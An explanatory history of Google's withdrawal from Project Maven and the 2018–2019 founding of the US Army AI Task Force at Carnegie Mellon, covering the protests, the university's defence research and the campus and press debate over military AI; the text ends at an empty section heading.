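# The US Army AI Task Force at Carnegie Mellon and the Google Project Maven protest

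## Google, Project Maven and Carnegie Mellon's military research before October 2018

In June 2018 Google told staff that it would not renew its contract with Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses machine learning to find and label objects in drone and other surveillance imagery. More than 4,000 employees had signed a letter against the work. Six months later Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) in Pittsburgh became the hub of a new US Army AI Task Force, as Nagel (2018) announced for the university in *Army AI Task Force Selects Carnegie Mellon as New Hub*. A writer for the trade news site Breaking Defense observed that CMU could connect the Army with a civilian AI world in which Google and others had refused to work with the military. *CMU quietly hosts Project Maven offshoot through Army AI Task Force* (Tunnard, 2019) reported that the task force was developing an offshoot of Maven.

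### How Project Maven worked

Robert Work, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, set up Project Maven on 26 April 2017. His memo, the US Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), gave the programme its formal name and the narrow first job of automating part of the viewing of drone video for the campaign against Islamic State. Drones were collecting far more footage than the Pentagon had people to watch.

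Most of the labour happens before the system runs. People label vehicles and other objects in stored footage, and engineers train a computer-vision model on the labelled images until it can detect the same kinds of object in new footage. When the system is in use, the model detects and classifies objects in video from the drone and raises alerts, and a human analyst reviews what it has flagged.

Colonel Drew Cukor, who ran the team, described the project at a 2017 conference, as reported in the US Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*. The first models were to recognise 38 classes of object. Government analysts cleaned the data, and an outside company provided labelling services. Cukor hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work as before, and said that AI would not be selecting targets "any time soon".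 He also credited researchers at four universities, including Carnegie Mellon, for the state of computer vision that the project depended on.

Google joined Project Maven in September 2017 under an 18-month contract. *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*, by Conger and Cameron, made its involvement public in March 2018. A Google spokesperson told them that the company was providing programming interfaces for TensorFlow, its open-source machine-learning library, to help recognise objects in unclassified data. The spokesperson said the software flagged images for human review and was "for non-offensive uses only". The Pentagon would not describe Google's role. Conger and Cameron also reported that Maven let the military follow individuals as they came and went from different places, which is much closer to targeting than counting vehicles is.

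How much Google was contributing remained in dispute. Academics who wrote to the company that spring said it was supplying engineering expertise as well as free software. Gizmodo (2018) pointed out that the Pentagon could keep using open-source code whatever Google decided. The main things the protesters could press the company to withhold were therefore its engineers' help and its name.

### The protest, February to June 2018

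Many employees first heard of the contract in late February, when word of it spread on an internal mailing list. By 4 April more than 3,100 of them, including dozens of senior engineers, had signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as Shane and Wakabayashi (2018) reported in *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project*. (The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Some students, faculty remain uneasy about CMU's Army AI Task Force* (2019) puts the employees' rally in June, which is the month of Google's decision; the letter was two months older.)

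The signatories wrote that "Google should not be in the business of war". They wanted Google to cancel Maven, and to publish and enforce a policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. They argued that this kind of surveillance could assist missions with "potentially lethal outcomes" and irreparably harm Google's brand and its ability to recruit. Hsu's *Google Decides Not to Renew a Military AI Contract* highlights this passage. The signatories answered the objection that Microsoft and Amazon were doing similar work by saying that this made it no less risky for Google.

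Management first responded in the second week of April, when Diane Greene, the head of Google Cloud, told a staff meeting that the company was drafting ethical principles and would not take on more work like Maven until it had them. She was sorry that Google had signed the contract without any, according to Fortune (2018), citing the defence news site Defense One. In a statement that month, Google defended the technology as a way to save lives and spare people "highly tedious work".

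In mid-May Gizmodo reported that about a dozen employees were resigning and that the petition had nearly 4,000 signatures. Some of those leaving objected to any military work. Others thought people, not algorithms, should do such sensitive work. Several complained that executives had stopped listening and that the promised policy had not appeared. One thought the company should have dealt with the ethics before it signed a contract.

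In the same week, academics joined the protest with an open letter, *Researchers in Support of Google Employees*, from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of scholars who campaign against autonomous weapons. Lucy Suchman, Peter Asaro and Lilly Irani, a former Google employee, wrote the letter. It had a little over 90 signatories on the day of release, according to Stanford CIS's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract*. By 25 June it had 1,179. The early signatories included two from Carnegie Mellon, the computer scientist Sarah Kiesler and the roboticist Illah Nourbakhsh. The academics asked Google to end the contract, to commit not to develop military technologies or let the military use the personal data it held, and to support a ban on autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that can select and attack targets without further human decision.

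Their argument went further than the employees'. They wrote that the United States was already carrying out drone strikes on people it identified by patterns of behaviour seen from the air, and that the legality of such strikes was in doubt. They argued that better image analysis would support this practice without making it more accountable. They also expected commanders who came to trust the software to relax human review, and they cited reports that the Pentagon planned to put image analysis on the drones themselves, including armed ones. They thought it would then be a short step to drones that kill without supervision.

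This last part is a forecast, and Cukor had told his audience something different about the near term. But the technical point behind it is hard to dismiss. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley who accepts some military uses of AI, such as reconnaissance, told Hsu that the same recognition software could be combined with a vision-guided missile to make an autonomous weapon. Russell proposed a treaty banning autonomous weapons, which would let Google's researchers work on defence without fearing that their work would be used to kill people.

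On Friday 1 June, Greene told her staff that the contract would end in March 2019 and that there would be "no follow-on to Maven". Fortune's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018) reported a final count of more than 4,000 signatures and at least a dozen resignations.

### What Google gave up and what it kept

The employees and the academics had asked Google to cancel the contract, but Google instead chose not to renew it. On 7 June, Greene (2018) wrote in *Incorporating Google’s AI Principles into Google Cloud* that "Google Cloud honors its contracts" and that the company was working with the Pentagon to meet its remaining obligations. About nine months of work remained.

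In March 2019, The Intercept (2019) obtained an email in which a Google executive repeated the pledge not to renew the Project Maven contract. He wrote that another technology company, which he did not name, would take over the work after the contract expired and run some of it on Google's ordinary commercial cloud.

The principles that Pichai published on the same day as Greene's post were also narrower than the policy the employees wanted. In *AI at Google: our principles*, Google ruled out four kinds of application:

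- technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm;
- weapons, and other technologies whose principal purpose is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people;
- surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms";
- anything built for a purpose at odds with generally accepted principles of human rights and international law.

Pichai then listed military work that Google would go on doing: cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. It is not obvious that these rules would have excluded Maven itself. Its principal purpose was to sort video, and whether drone surveillance over a war zone breaks accepted norms was exactly what the two sides disagreed about. Google had given up one contract and future work on weapons, and had kept its freedom to judge the rest case by case. (It dropped the explicit weapons pledge in February 2025 and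 was back in classified military work by 2026, as Nolan (2026) recounts in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*.)

### The KAIST boycott

In February 2018 the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST), a leading South Korean university, opened a centre for military AI with Hanwha Systems, an arms company. Korean press reports described the project as joining a global competition to develop autonomous arms. On 4 April, the day the New York Times reported the Google letter, the Australian AI researcher Toby Walsh released a letter calling for a boycott of KAIST. Its signatories said they would not visit KAIST, host its staff or contribute to its research until its president assured them that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control".

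*AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute* (Conn, 2018) includes the full list of signatories. It names 57 AI and robotics researchers from around the world, including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, though the statement that ended the boycott counts 56. Only four worked in the United States, at Maryland, Michigan, Berkeley and Cornell. None gave Carnegie Mellon as an affiliation. At least a dozen of the 57, including Walsh, Bengio and Suchman, later signed the academics' letter to Google.

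The boycott was over in five days. KAIST's president, Sung-Chul Shin, said the university had no intention of developing "lethal autonomous weapons systems and killer robots" and would do no research on autonomous weapons outside meaningful human control, and the signatories resumed contact. They had never asked KAIST to break with Hanwha or to stop military research. Walsh told Times Higher Education that AI had legitimate military uses, such as clearing minefields (*Korean university 'killer robots' boycott called off*, 2018). The boycott showed that outside researchers could quickly extract a promise about one class of weapon. The case is a poor guide to what they could achieve at a university whose military partner wants help with logistics or with reading drone video, since its president could give Shin's assurance and continue that work.

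### Carnegie Mellon in the spring of 2018

Carnegie Mellon was a far bigger military contractor than Google and had been one for decades. The fullest account of its position at the time comes from Brian Conway, a reporter at the nonprofit Pittsburgh newsroom PublicSource, who looked into the university's defence work that April. Administrators declined several interview requests.

In the fiscal year that ended on 30 June 2017, Carnegie Mellon spent $172 million received directly from the Defense Department and $22 million received through other grant-holders. The total was slightly lower than the year before, when the figures were $182 million and $17 million. Most of this money went to the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a research centre that the university runs and the Defense Department sponsors. Much of the SEI's work is secret. In 2015 the department renewed the SEI's contract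 for five years at $732 million, with an option for five more years at $1 billion.

The military robots came from elsewhere, mainly the National Robotics Engineering Center (NREC), the university's applied robotics centre in the Lawrenceville district. Conway's list of its projects includes:

- sensing and autonomy packages for Black Knight, a 12-ton unmanned combat vehicle, with the British arms company BAE Systems;
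- a path planner for Sea Hunter, an autonomous vessel that tracks submarines;
- sensors that let a four-legged load carrier from Boston Dynamics follow a human leader;
- joint operations between an unmanned Black Hawk helicopter and a ground robot.

Carnegie Mellon was also one of five partners working out tactics for swarms of up to 250 drones and ground robots that would accompany small infantry units in cities.

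Local activists objected to Carnegie Mellon's military research. The title of Democracy Now!'s *Carnegie Military University* came from a 2004 interview with David Meieran, who had left his graduate studies at the university to campaign against the Iraq war. He recalled that thousands of people had gathered outside the SEI in January 2003, and said his group was now campaigning against Gladiator, an unmanned vehicle with a machine gun on top. Meieran complained that the university habitually described such machines as dual-use, much like a driverless car. In *Killer Robots Cast Long Shadows Over Academe*, Calvin Pollak (2017), a doctoral student in rhetoric, argued that remote and robotic weapons are wrong because they let officials and citizens detach themselves from the killing done in their name.

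Pollak was by then a leading voice in Students for a Democratic Society (SDS), a campus group named after the 1960s organisation. In early April 2018 Pollak and another member, first-year student Shori Sims, met Gary Fedder, the vice provost for research, to ask for more openness about how the university's work served the military. They told PublicSource that the meeting disappointed them. They understood Fedder to mean that his office checked whether classified research took place where the rules allowed it, but not whether the research was right. Fedder did not respond to PublicSource, so this account comes only from the students.

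It fits the written policy, though. Carnegie Mellon prohibits classified research "except when confined to the semi-autonomous units", which include the SEI, the Mellon Institute and NREC, where the Army later put its task force. Professors may consult on classified projects, and students may work on them if this does not seriously delay their degrees. None of the rules PublicSource reported depend on a project's purpose. Subrata Ghoshroy, a researcher at MIT, told PublicSource that this was normal, and that American research universities let individual professors judge what a project is for, whereas many German universities had begun to scrutinise defence research.

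PublicSource also found two links to Maven before anyone had publicly proposed a task force at Carnegie Mellon. SEI researchers were using machine learning to turn long drone surveillance videos into searchable summaries of the important moments for the teams watching the feeds, and the institute's online materials described the work as similar to Maven. A Pentagon spokesperson, Major Audricia Harris, also confirmed by email that the university had ties to the programme. Harris wrote that Maven "regularly seeks advice from the nation's top academic AI institutions", including Carnegie Mellon.

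Neither finding shows that Carnegie Mellon was a Maven contractor. Similar work does not establish a contract, and Harris did not say who gave the advice, what it covered, or whether anyone was paid for it. Still, the university was advising the programme in the same month that Google's employees were demanding that their company leave it, and there was no comparable revolt at Carnegie Mellon. PublicSource counted about 50 students at a rally against gun violence and state violence, where Pollak saw a drone overhead and asked whether it belonged to the police or the university.

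One laboratory on campus, the CREATE Lab in the Robotics Institute, forbids military funding and designs tools for the benefit of society. Nourbakhsh, who signed the academics' letter, runs it. (The lab and PublicSource share a funder, the Heinz Endowments.) He shared the common worry about robots that make life-and-death decisions, but he was more concerned that powerful AI would concentrate power in corporations and governments at the expense of everyone else. Engineers "often underestimate their own downstream importance", he said. He was not optimistic, except about his students, whom he found more socially aware and more upset about surveillance than any he had taught in 22 years. His ban on military funding applied only to his own lab, which matched Ghoshroy's description of how the American system works.

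### Andrew Moore's move to Google

On 10 September 2018 Google hired Andrew Moore, the dean of Carnegie Mellon's School of Computer Science. Greene (2018), in *Google Cloud AI*, announced that Moore would advise Google Cloud's AI group until the end of the year and then lead it from Pittsburgh. Moore had worked at Google from 2006 to 2014. Farnam Jahanian, Carnegie Mellon's president, welcomed the appointment as a way to strengthen the university's long partnership with Google.

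Moore replaced Fei-Fei Li, who Greene said was returning to her professorship at Stanford "as originally planned". Greene did not describe Moore's hiring as planned, and she did not mention Maven.

Business Insider reported within days that Moore was co-chairing a task force on AI and national security with Robert Work, who had signed the Maven memo. The group belonged to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank with close ties to the military, and was unrelated to the Army's later task force despite the similar name. A former Google employee said Moore's appointment at Google was "like a punch in the face" to those who had signed the letter. In a 2017 talk, Moore had said that it was now practical for autonomous drones to watch nearly the whole world, though he added that he was not saying anyone would want this. When he joined Work's group, he had stressed that AI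 systems should leave "ultimate decision authority with the human". The Next Web's *Google Cloud’s new AI head comes with his own ties* (2018) doubted that this would reassure the staff.

Moore was plainly at ease with defence work. It is unclear whether that influenced Google's decision to hire him, and the company declined to comment. On Greene's timetable, he would still be dean when the Army created its task force on 2 October and when Carnegie Mellon announced on 4 December that it would be the hub.

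## How the Army set up its AI Task Force at Carnegie Mellon, June 2018 to February 2019

The Army's task force came out of two reorganisations, one across the Pentagon and one within the Army. Both were under way before Google told its staff on 1 June 2018 that it would let the Maven contract lapse.

### Two reorganisations and a directive

The idea of a central Pentagon body for AI goes back to October 2016, when the Defense Innovation Board, an outside advisory board to the Secretary of Defense, recommended one, according to GovAI's *JAIC*. Google joined Maven eleven months later. In April 2018 James Mattis, the Secretary of Defense, and other officials said the department would set up a centre for its roughly 600 AI projects, according to the trade site MeriTalk. Mattis's deputy, Patrick Shanahan, created the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) by memorandum on 27 June.

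Shanahan put the JAIC under the department's chief information officer, Dana Deasy. The JAIC's main job was to run large AI projects, which he called National Mission Initiatives, on urgent problems that several services shared. It would also build common tools and data, strengthen ties with industry and draft standards for developing AI. Deasy had 30 days to list the first initiatives, and Project Maven was to move into the new centre. The services had to coordinate with the JAIC on any AI project costing more than $15 million a year, according to the summary of the memorandum in National Law Review's *Covington Artificial Intelligence Update* (2018). This requirement gave the Army a reason to find out what AI work it was doing.

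The Army was meanwhile building a new modernisation headquarters, Army Futures Command. Mark Esper, the Secretary of the Army, signed its founding order, *Establishment of United States Army Futures Command* (Department of the Army, 2018), on Monday 4 June. This was the next working day after Google's announcement, too soon for the order to be a reply to it. The order moved the Army's research and engineering command into the new headquarters. It also made permanent eight "cross-functional teams", which the Army had been trying out since October 2017. Each team pursues one modernisation priority, such as long-range artillery. The headquarters opened in Austin, Texas, where on 24 August the Army's chief of staff promoted John Murray to full general to lead it, as Walker and Wagner (2018) reported in *Lt. Gen. John M. Murray promoted to general*.

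Two days before that promotion, Lieutenant General Bruce Crawford, the Army's chief information officer, told a conference in Georgia that the Army would probably set up an AI task force within 90 days. In an interview afterwards he was more tentative, calling it "an idea that the Army is considering". He gave the JAIC as the reason, because the Army had to organise itself to keep in step with the department, and its leaders accepted that it lacked "the institutional knowledge to deliver on the strategy". Crawford did not mention Google or any university in SIGNAL Magazine's account of his remarks, *Army Considering Artificial Intelligence Task Force* (2018).

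Esper signed Army Directive 2018-18, which established the task force, 41 days later, on 2 October. Britzky (2019), in *The Army launched its new AI task force and it's making people nervous*, quotes two of its instructions, on finding machine-learning work already under way and on a framework for small projects. A later slide briefing by the Army AI Task Force has the full list of tasks:

- identify existing machine-learning initiatives;
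- develop ways of scaling projects up to the whole Army;
- review policies that impede the use of AI;
- establish an AI test bed;
- develop a plan for managing talent;
- support the JAIC's National Mission Initiatives.

The slides are a paraphrase, but probably an accurate one, because Murray went through the first five items in a speech that November. A year later, Colonel Douglas Matty, the task force's deputy director, told the Army's news service that the unit's charter included support for the JAIC, which agrees with the sixth item. Nothing on the list requires the task force to be based at a university.

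### Several launch dates

Murray announced the location at an AI symposium that the Association of the United States Army held in Detroit on 28 and 29 November. He said that the task force was "operating primarily" at NREC, Carnegie Mellon's applied robotics centre. The task force's deputy, a colonel, was already working there. Carnegie Mellon made its own announcement on 4 December. On 1 February 2019, Esper, Murray and the university's president, Farnam Jahanian, held an activation ceremony at NREC.

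Accounts of when the unit began differ by up to five months. Army Futures Command's official biography, *Brigadier General Matt Easley*, dates his start as director to September 2018. A report of 3 December, reposted by the CMU Robotics Institute (2018), calls the task force a month old, and Britzky dates the launch to the February ceremony. The best date is 2 October, which Inside Defense confirms as the date of the directive and which the task force uses in its own slides. Easley may well have had the job before the paperwork was finished, and the unit that Murray and Esper "activated" in February already had an office and staff.

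Google's decision came four months before the Army founded its task force and eight months before the ceremony. The Army had chosen Carnegie Mellon by late November, but the officials who spoke about the choice did not say when they had made it or which other universities they had considered.

### The unit and its money

Easley told Breaking Defense (*Army AI Task Force Comes To Pittsburgh, c/o CMU*) that he expected the task force to have fewer than 20 people, about two-thirds of them in uniform and the rest government civilians. He would work near Washington, close to the Pentagon's leadership, and his deputy would run the main office in Pittsburgh. Unusually for a general, Easley had a doctorate in computer science, was on leave from a job as a systems engineer at Boeing, and had written path-planning software for two entries in the driverless-vehicle races that had made Carnegie Mellon's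 robots well known.

The unit filled slowly, and in March 2019 it had half of its planned staff of about 16 (Kimmons, 2019, *Army leaders discuss benefits, challenges with AI systems*). By October five officers and two Army employees were working at NREC. Five university employees there formed an "AI Hub" to deal with other universities and companies (Sheftick, 2019, *AI Task Force taking giant leaps forward*). Its programme manager, Josh Cauvel, explained that "Army language doesn't always translate into academic."

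A team this small could not do much research itself and planned to work through others. Easley wanted the Army to stop spreading "a little bit of money" across many universities and concentrate on a few. He was considering satellite offices like those of the Defense Innovation Unit, which deals with technology firms for the Pentagon. The Army invited eleven other universities and university systems to the February ceremony, including MIT, Georgia Tech, Texas A&M and the University of Pittsburgh, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Hosts Activation of U.S. Army AI Task Force* (2019).

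Neither side disclosed what the arrangement was worth. Jahanian said only that Army money would go to the other partners as well as to Carnegie Mellon. NEXTpittsburgh's *U.S. Army launches AI Task Force at CMU, stirring concerns about lethal machines* reported that the unit had not yet settled its budget or its broader mission, so there may have been no figure to disclose. The $72 million that press coverage often mentions alongside the task force was for a separate agreement, a five-year programme in which Carnegie Mellon would lead a consortium of universities. The Army Research Laboratory announced it in March 2019.

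### The leaders' case for the partnership

At the ceremony, Esper argued mainly that AI could reduce casualties. He said many soldiers had died in Iraq on routine supply runs from Kuwait City to Baghdad, and that convoys led by AI would have put fewer of them on the road. "I'd rather not fight a war", he added, and he thought mastering AI would leave the country better placed to protect its people. He also said that "whoever gets there first will maintain a decisive edge on the battlefield", as Linder (2019) reported in *To prepare for the future battlefield*.

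The convoy example suited NREC, a robotics centre known for driverless vehicles. It is also easy to accept, because a self-driving truck isn't a weapon. The argument about developing AI first covers far more, including weapons, and speed has its own dangers. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who wrote a book on autonomous weapons, agreed with Esper that any country wanting an adequate defence would have to invest in AI. But he warned of a "flash war", in which opposing algorithms interact unexpectedly and a crisis escalates faster than people can respond. He expected nearly all military uses to be unproblematic, mostly in fields like logistics and energy efficiency, and wanted public discussion of the rest (WITF's *CMU, U.S. Army Partner To Create AI For Future Wars* has both men's remarks).

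Murray said that the Army had "one single purpose", to make its soldiers and units more effective, and that the best validation of the task force's tools would be never having to use them. Less than two weeks after the ceremony, Easley told a workshop of defence analysts that there was a "global race to develop artificial intelligence", and that it would bring ethical and privacy challenges as well as military ones, according to the U.S. Army (2019).

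Jahanian justified Carnegie Mellon's participation by saying that it had worked with the Defense Department for more than 70 years, that science moves faster when researchers engage with real problems, and that the university had an obligation to use its knowledge to strengthen national defence. His examples were tools that take soldiers "out of harm's way" and algorithms that could save billions of dollars in maintenance, as Mericle (2019) reported in *How CMU is preparing for the battleground of the future*. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette reported that he described the university's past defence research as unclassified, but that description cannot apply to the secret work at the Software Engineering Institute.

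### Press releases and projects

Carnegie Mellon gave the same three priorities in both of its press releases, and none of them was a weapon. Murray went beyond them on the day of the launch when, asked about the near term, he told reporters that he could imagine facial recognition helping in combat. He said an enemy in street clothes is much harder to identify than one in uniform, who is easy to recognize. As Linder reported it, Murray's point was that the technology would let the military select targets more precisely.

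Murray was imagining a use and did not announce a project. A facial recognition system compares a face with a stored set of known faces, so it can pick out a fighter only if someone has already put that person on a list, and it cannot tell which side a stranger is on. Still, Murray, the general in charge of the task force, had brought up the selection of human targets, the use Google's protesters had feared most.

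Over the following months, officials' lists of priorities also came to differ from the press releases. Matty gave the last of these lists in an interview with a defence writer, which Fox News published as *Army details mission of AI Task Force*.

| Source and date | Priorities or projects |
|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon's releases, December 2018 and February 2019 (Nagel; Carnegie Mellon University) | Equipment maintenance and logistics; situational awareness; humanitarian assistance and disaster relief |
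| Michael McQuade, the university's vice president for research, February 2019 (Pittsburgh Post-Gazette) | Predictive maintenance; automated logistics |
| Easley, March 2019 (Kimmons) | Faster security clearances; finding military objects such as tanks in imagery |
| Matty, September 2019 (Fox News) | Talent management; predictive maintenance for Black Hawk helicopters; long-range precision fires; the Next Generation Combat Vehicle |

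Disaster relief appears only in the university's releases. It may have come from the JAIC, whose first major project was to use AI in the military's response to natural disasters. In December the university called its three items "the military's current priorities", and by February the same three had become the task force's own priorities. Work on maintenance, however, was under way, with data scientists building an application to tell helicopter crews when parts needed attention.

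McQuade told the Post-Gazette in February that maintenance and logistics were the "immediate focus". Within a month Easley described two pilot projects, and neither was about maintenance or logistics. One tested an algorithm for finding a rival power's tanks in images. Easley compared it to the way a phone camera picks out heads in a photograph, which is a simpler task than identifying the people. The term "situational awareness" in the press releases is broad enough to cover this, so they were not false, but a reader would have struggled to guess from them that one of the unit's first projects would be a search for tanks.

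Matty explained that the Army has to find a target before artillery can fire at it from long range. The task force wanted to speed up that search by running AI over commercial satellite pictures and drone footage, using capabilities like those developed for Project Maven. For the combat vehicle, it was building a package of sensors to help crews recognise threats. Matty described software that finds targets, but not software that decides to fire. He also said that all four of his initiatives came from Esper's directive of October 2018. If he was right, work on long-range fires was part of the task force's assignment two months before Carnegie Mellon issued its first press release.

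### Did Google's withdrawal influence the choice?

The suggestion that it did comes from the Breaking Defense report of Murray's speech in Detroit. The report presented Carnegie Mellon as a bridge to a civilian world where key players such as Google had "outright refused to work directly with the military", then quoted Murray on extending a network "across the academic and industrial ecosystems". The words about Google are the writer's own. Murray did not mention the company in the long passage of his speech that Breaking Defense printed, and Easley did not mention it in his interview with the same writer.

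In their reported remarks from 2018 and 2019, Esper, Murray and Easley never gave Google's withdrawal as a reason for going to Carnegie Mellon. Esper had an obvious opportunity to do so on 5 June 2018, four days after Google's announcement, when an interviewer at the Brookings Institution asked what worried him about the defence industry. According to the transcript, *A Discussion on Priorities for the U.S. Army with Secretary Mark Esper* (2018), he replied that the Army needed to reach a broader set of partners, including small businesses, allies and the "non-defense sector", but he named no company. In a November 2025 interview, reposted on his website beside *Esper Visits Carnegie Mellon*, he recalled setting up the AI centre and welcomed a "180-degree turn" towards defence among Silicon Valley's investors, but he did not connect the two.

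Their silence is limited evidence, because a general standing beside a university president has little reason to tell reporters that a technology company had turned the Pentagon down. Other senior figures did complain. At a security forum in November 2018, General Joe Dunford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, criticised companies that sought business in China and "then don't want to work with the U.S. military". Robert Work, who had founded Maven, called it the "absolutely least objectionable thing" the Pentagon could have asked of Google. Breaking Defense reported both remarks, and neither man mentioned Carnegie Mellon.

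Google's decision changed what the Pentagon did. On 28 June, the day after Shanahan created the JAIC, officials read in an internal memo, "We have stumbled unprepared into a contest over the strategic narrative." The Center for Public Integrity's *The Pentagon tries to win hearts and minds in Silicon Valley* describes two responses. The department gave the JAIC an opening mission that few engineers would object to, and it asked the Defense Innovation Board to draft ethical principles for military AI. That account does not include the Army's task force. More than a dozen large defence firms offered to take over Google's share of Maven, so the Pentagon was not short of contractors, but it lacked the goodwill of civilian AI experts. A university could plausibly help with that.

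The planners of the Detroit symposium had this problem in mind, and their list of topics included how the Army should deal with industries "which may not want to share their technologies with the U.S. military" (AUSA, 2018). Murray told the audience that many of the AI applications exciting military leaders were new uses of tools the private sector had had for about a decade. If the Army believed this, it would want a base among civilian researchers, and Google's refusal must have made that need feel more pressing.

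That is an argument for settling at some civilian institution. The reasons on record for choosing this one are more ordinary, and all of them would have applied if Google had renewed its contract. Matty said that the Army had been able to use "existing relationships" between Carnegie Mellon and the Defense Department through the Army Research Laboratory. NREC had sensors, vehicles and computing that his team could borrow. "We're not starting from zero", he said. U.S. News ranked the university's graduate programme in AI first in the country, and Easley wanted to concentrate on a few leading universities. The JAIC's timetable, meanwhile, explains why the Army acted that autumn, though not why it went to Pittsburgh. (Esper also comes from Pittsburgh, as he told his audience at Brookings. Nobody has offered that as a reason, and the evidence for it is circumstantial, as it is for Google.)

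The network the task force later built gives the Breaking Defense theory little support. By October 2019, nine universities had formal agreements with the unit, its contracts manager was approaching small businesses and technology incubators, and Matty was still speaking of "potential industry partners". Sheftick's account of the task force's first year names no large technology company among them.

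## The debate on campus and in the press, February to October 2019

Seventeen days after the activation ceremony at NREC, the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette published the fullest account of opposition on campus. The critics were Students for a Democratic Society (SDS), which had questioned the university's military research the year before, and Robert Strauss, a professor of economics and public policy. Much of their criticism concerned how the university had made its decision.

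### Consultation and secrecy

In an article for The Tartan, the student newspaper, SDS complained that Farnam Jahanian, the university's president, had committed Carnegie Mellon to the task force without asking students, faculty or staff. The group also disputed his claim that military AI would "benefit society". Wilson Ekern, its recruitment chair and a second-year student, told the Post-Gazette that the university had neither sought campus input nor announced the partnership. Carnegie Mellon had in fact announced it in a press release on 4 December, but the task force's deputy director was already working at NREC by then, so the release came too late for anyone to object beforehand.

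Strauss knew of no internal discussion either. He saw the new tie as part of an "accelerating decline" in faculty governance.

At the launch, reporters asked Jahanian whether the university had set up an ethics committee before partnering with the Army. He did not answer directly. According to Linder, he cited academia's duty to national defence and said that hosting the task force would let the university discuss the ethics of AI. He added that faculty choose their own research and can decline work that troubles them. Michael McQuade, the vice president for research, later said that students had the same flexibility.

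This protects an individual's conscience, but SDS and Strauss were asking who decides what the institution hosts. A discussion that starts after the Army has moved in is too late to affect whether the university takes part, though it can still affect how.

Strauss also worried about secrecy. When he arrived in 1979, he learned that classified defence research was not part of the university's culture, and some faculty spoke out against it. He thought the line had now blurred. McQuade replied that he expected the task force's initial projects to be unclassified, with findings open to scientists and the public.

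Well before 2019, the Software Engineering Institute was already doing secret work, and the university's rules already allowed classified research at NREC. McQuade's assurance was only an expectation, and it covered only the first projects. In September The Washington Times (2019) sent a reporter to NREC, where many of the projects on display involved "sensitive or proprietary research" that the paper could not reveal. That research was not necessarily classified, and some of it may have had nothing to do with the Army, but the public still could not study it.

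McQuade's description better fits a separate five-year, $72 million agreement with the Army Research Laboratory, which Carnegie Mellon University (2019) announced on 11 March. It was for "publishable AI research", according to Campus Technology's *Carnegie Mellon, Army Research Laboratory Partner for AI Research* (2019). The agreement averages $14.4 million a year for the whole consortium, less than a tenth of the direct Defense Department money that Carnegie Mellon alone spent in fiscal 2017. The laboratory's programme was not the task force's, so its openness is not evidence about the work at NREC.

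### Autonomous weapons and misread images

The best-known critic of the launch was Mary Wareham, who came from outside Pittsburgh. She was advocacy director of the arms division at Human Rights Watch and spoke for an international coalition that wants a treaty banning autonomous weapons. She told NEXTpittsburgh that things would "get out of hand" without rules. She argued that machines deciding when and how to use force would make tragic mistakes, and that it would be unclear who was accountable for them. At United Nations talks in Geneva in November 2018, most member states had proposed starting work on a treaty, but the United States and four other countries blocked it.

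At the press conference after the ceremony, Jahanian, Esper and Murray declined to endorse a full ban. Esper doubted that a treaty would work, because many countries "would do this stuff regardless of what the international community says". But Mericle reported that Esper and Murray said many more ethical discussions would have to take place before the task force worked on fully autonomous weapons.

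Toby Walsh, who had organised the KAIST boycott, answered the argument about other countries in a submission to the Defense Innovation Board, the Pentagon's outside advisers (*Public Comments*, 2019). He wrote that some states use chemical weapons, but the United States does not feel obliged to copy them. Treaties and sanctions have limited the spread of these weapons, he argued, and arms companies do not sell them. He also argued that a country does not need autonomous weapons to defend itself against them, since the best defence against a swarm of drones might be nets. He added that smarter weapons could be more precise and do less collateral damage without being fully autonomous.

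The comparison is weakest on enforcement. Inspectors can look for stocks of nerve agent, but whether a drone waits for a person's permission may depend on a few lines of its software. Esper's objection concerns whether other countries would obey a ban, but the Army could still decide for itself not to build such weapons.

Georgia Crowther, a graduate student at the university's Robotics Institute, wanted more than a treaty banning autonomous weapons, which would leave researchers free to help the Army with logistics or drone video. She wanted them to refuse that work as well. She hoped her fellow students would take up activism like that at Google, and said roboticists should think of themselves as "conscientious objectors" when the military wants their labour. She pointed out that NREC itself had humanitarian projects they could work on.

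David Danks, the head of the philosophy department, argued for taking part. In *The Balance of AI, Ethics and the Military* (Maderer, 2019), an interview with the university's communications office, he said that Carnegie Mellon might help the military achieve its goals more ethically, and "you can't do that if you're sitting on the sidelines". He added that researchers would learn through the task force what problems the military actually faced. He admitted that the university ran "the risk of being complicit in bad outcomes or abuses", and concluded that its involvement required oversight and vigilance.

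Danks thought killer robots were a long way off, and worried more about software that already shapes what commanders know. People are not good at telling a truck from a school bus in a satellite image, so they depend on machine learning. If the algorithm misclassifies a hospital, a commander may bomb it. Danks said he would be shocked if a misclassification had not already led to a bombing, though he cited no case.

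Two days before the interview appeared, Brigadier General Matt Easley, the task force's director, described the same weakness. According to Kimmons, he said many people want "a clean answer" about what an object is, but a system may be only 80 per cent confident. If that figure is accurate, one such identification in five is wrong. Easley proposed training operators to understand the results and to watch for enemies planting false information.

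Danks's hospital example is a harder case for the Army than Wareham's robots because a person orders the bombing, so a treaty requiring human control would not prevent the mistake. The example is also a problem for Danks's own argument. Engagement is better than refusal only if the university can influence how the Army uses the software. Danks made his case for engagement conditional on oversight, but Jahanian had been unable or unwilling to name any body that would provide it.

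### The Defense Innovation Board comes to Carnegie Mellon

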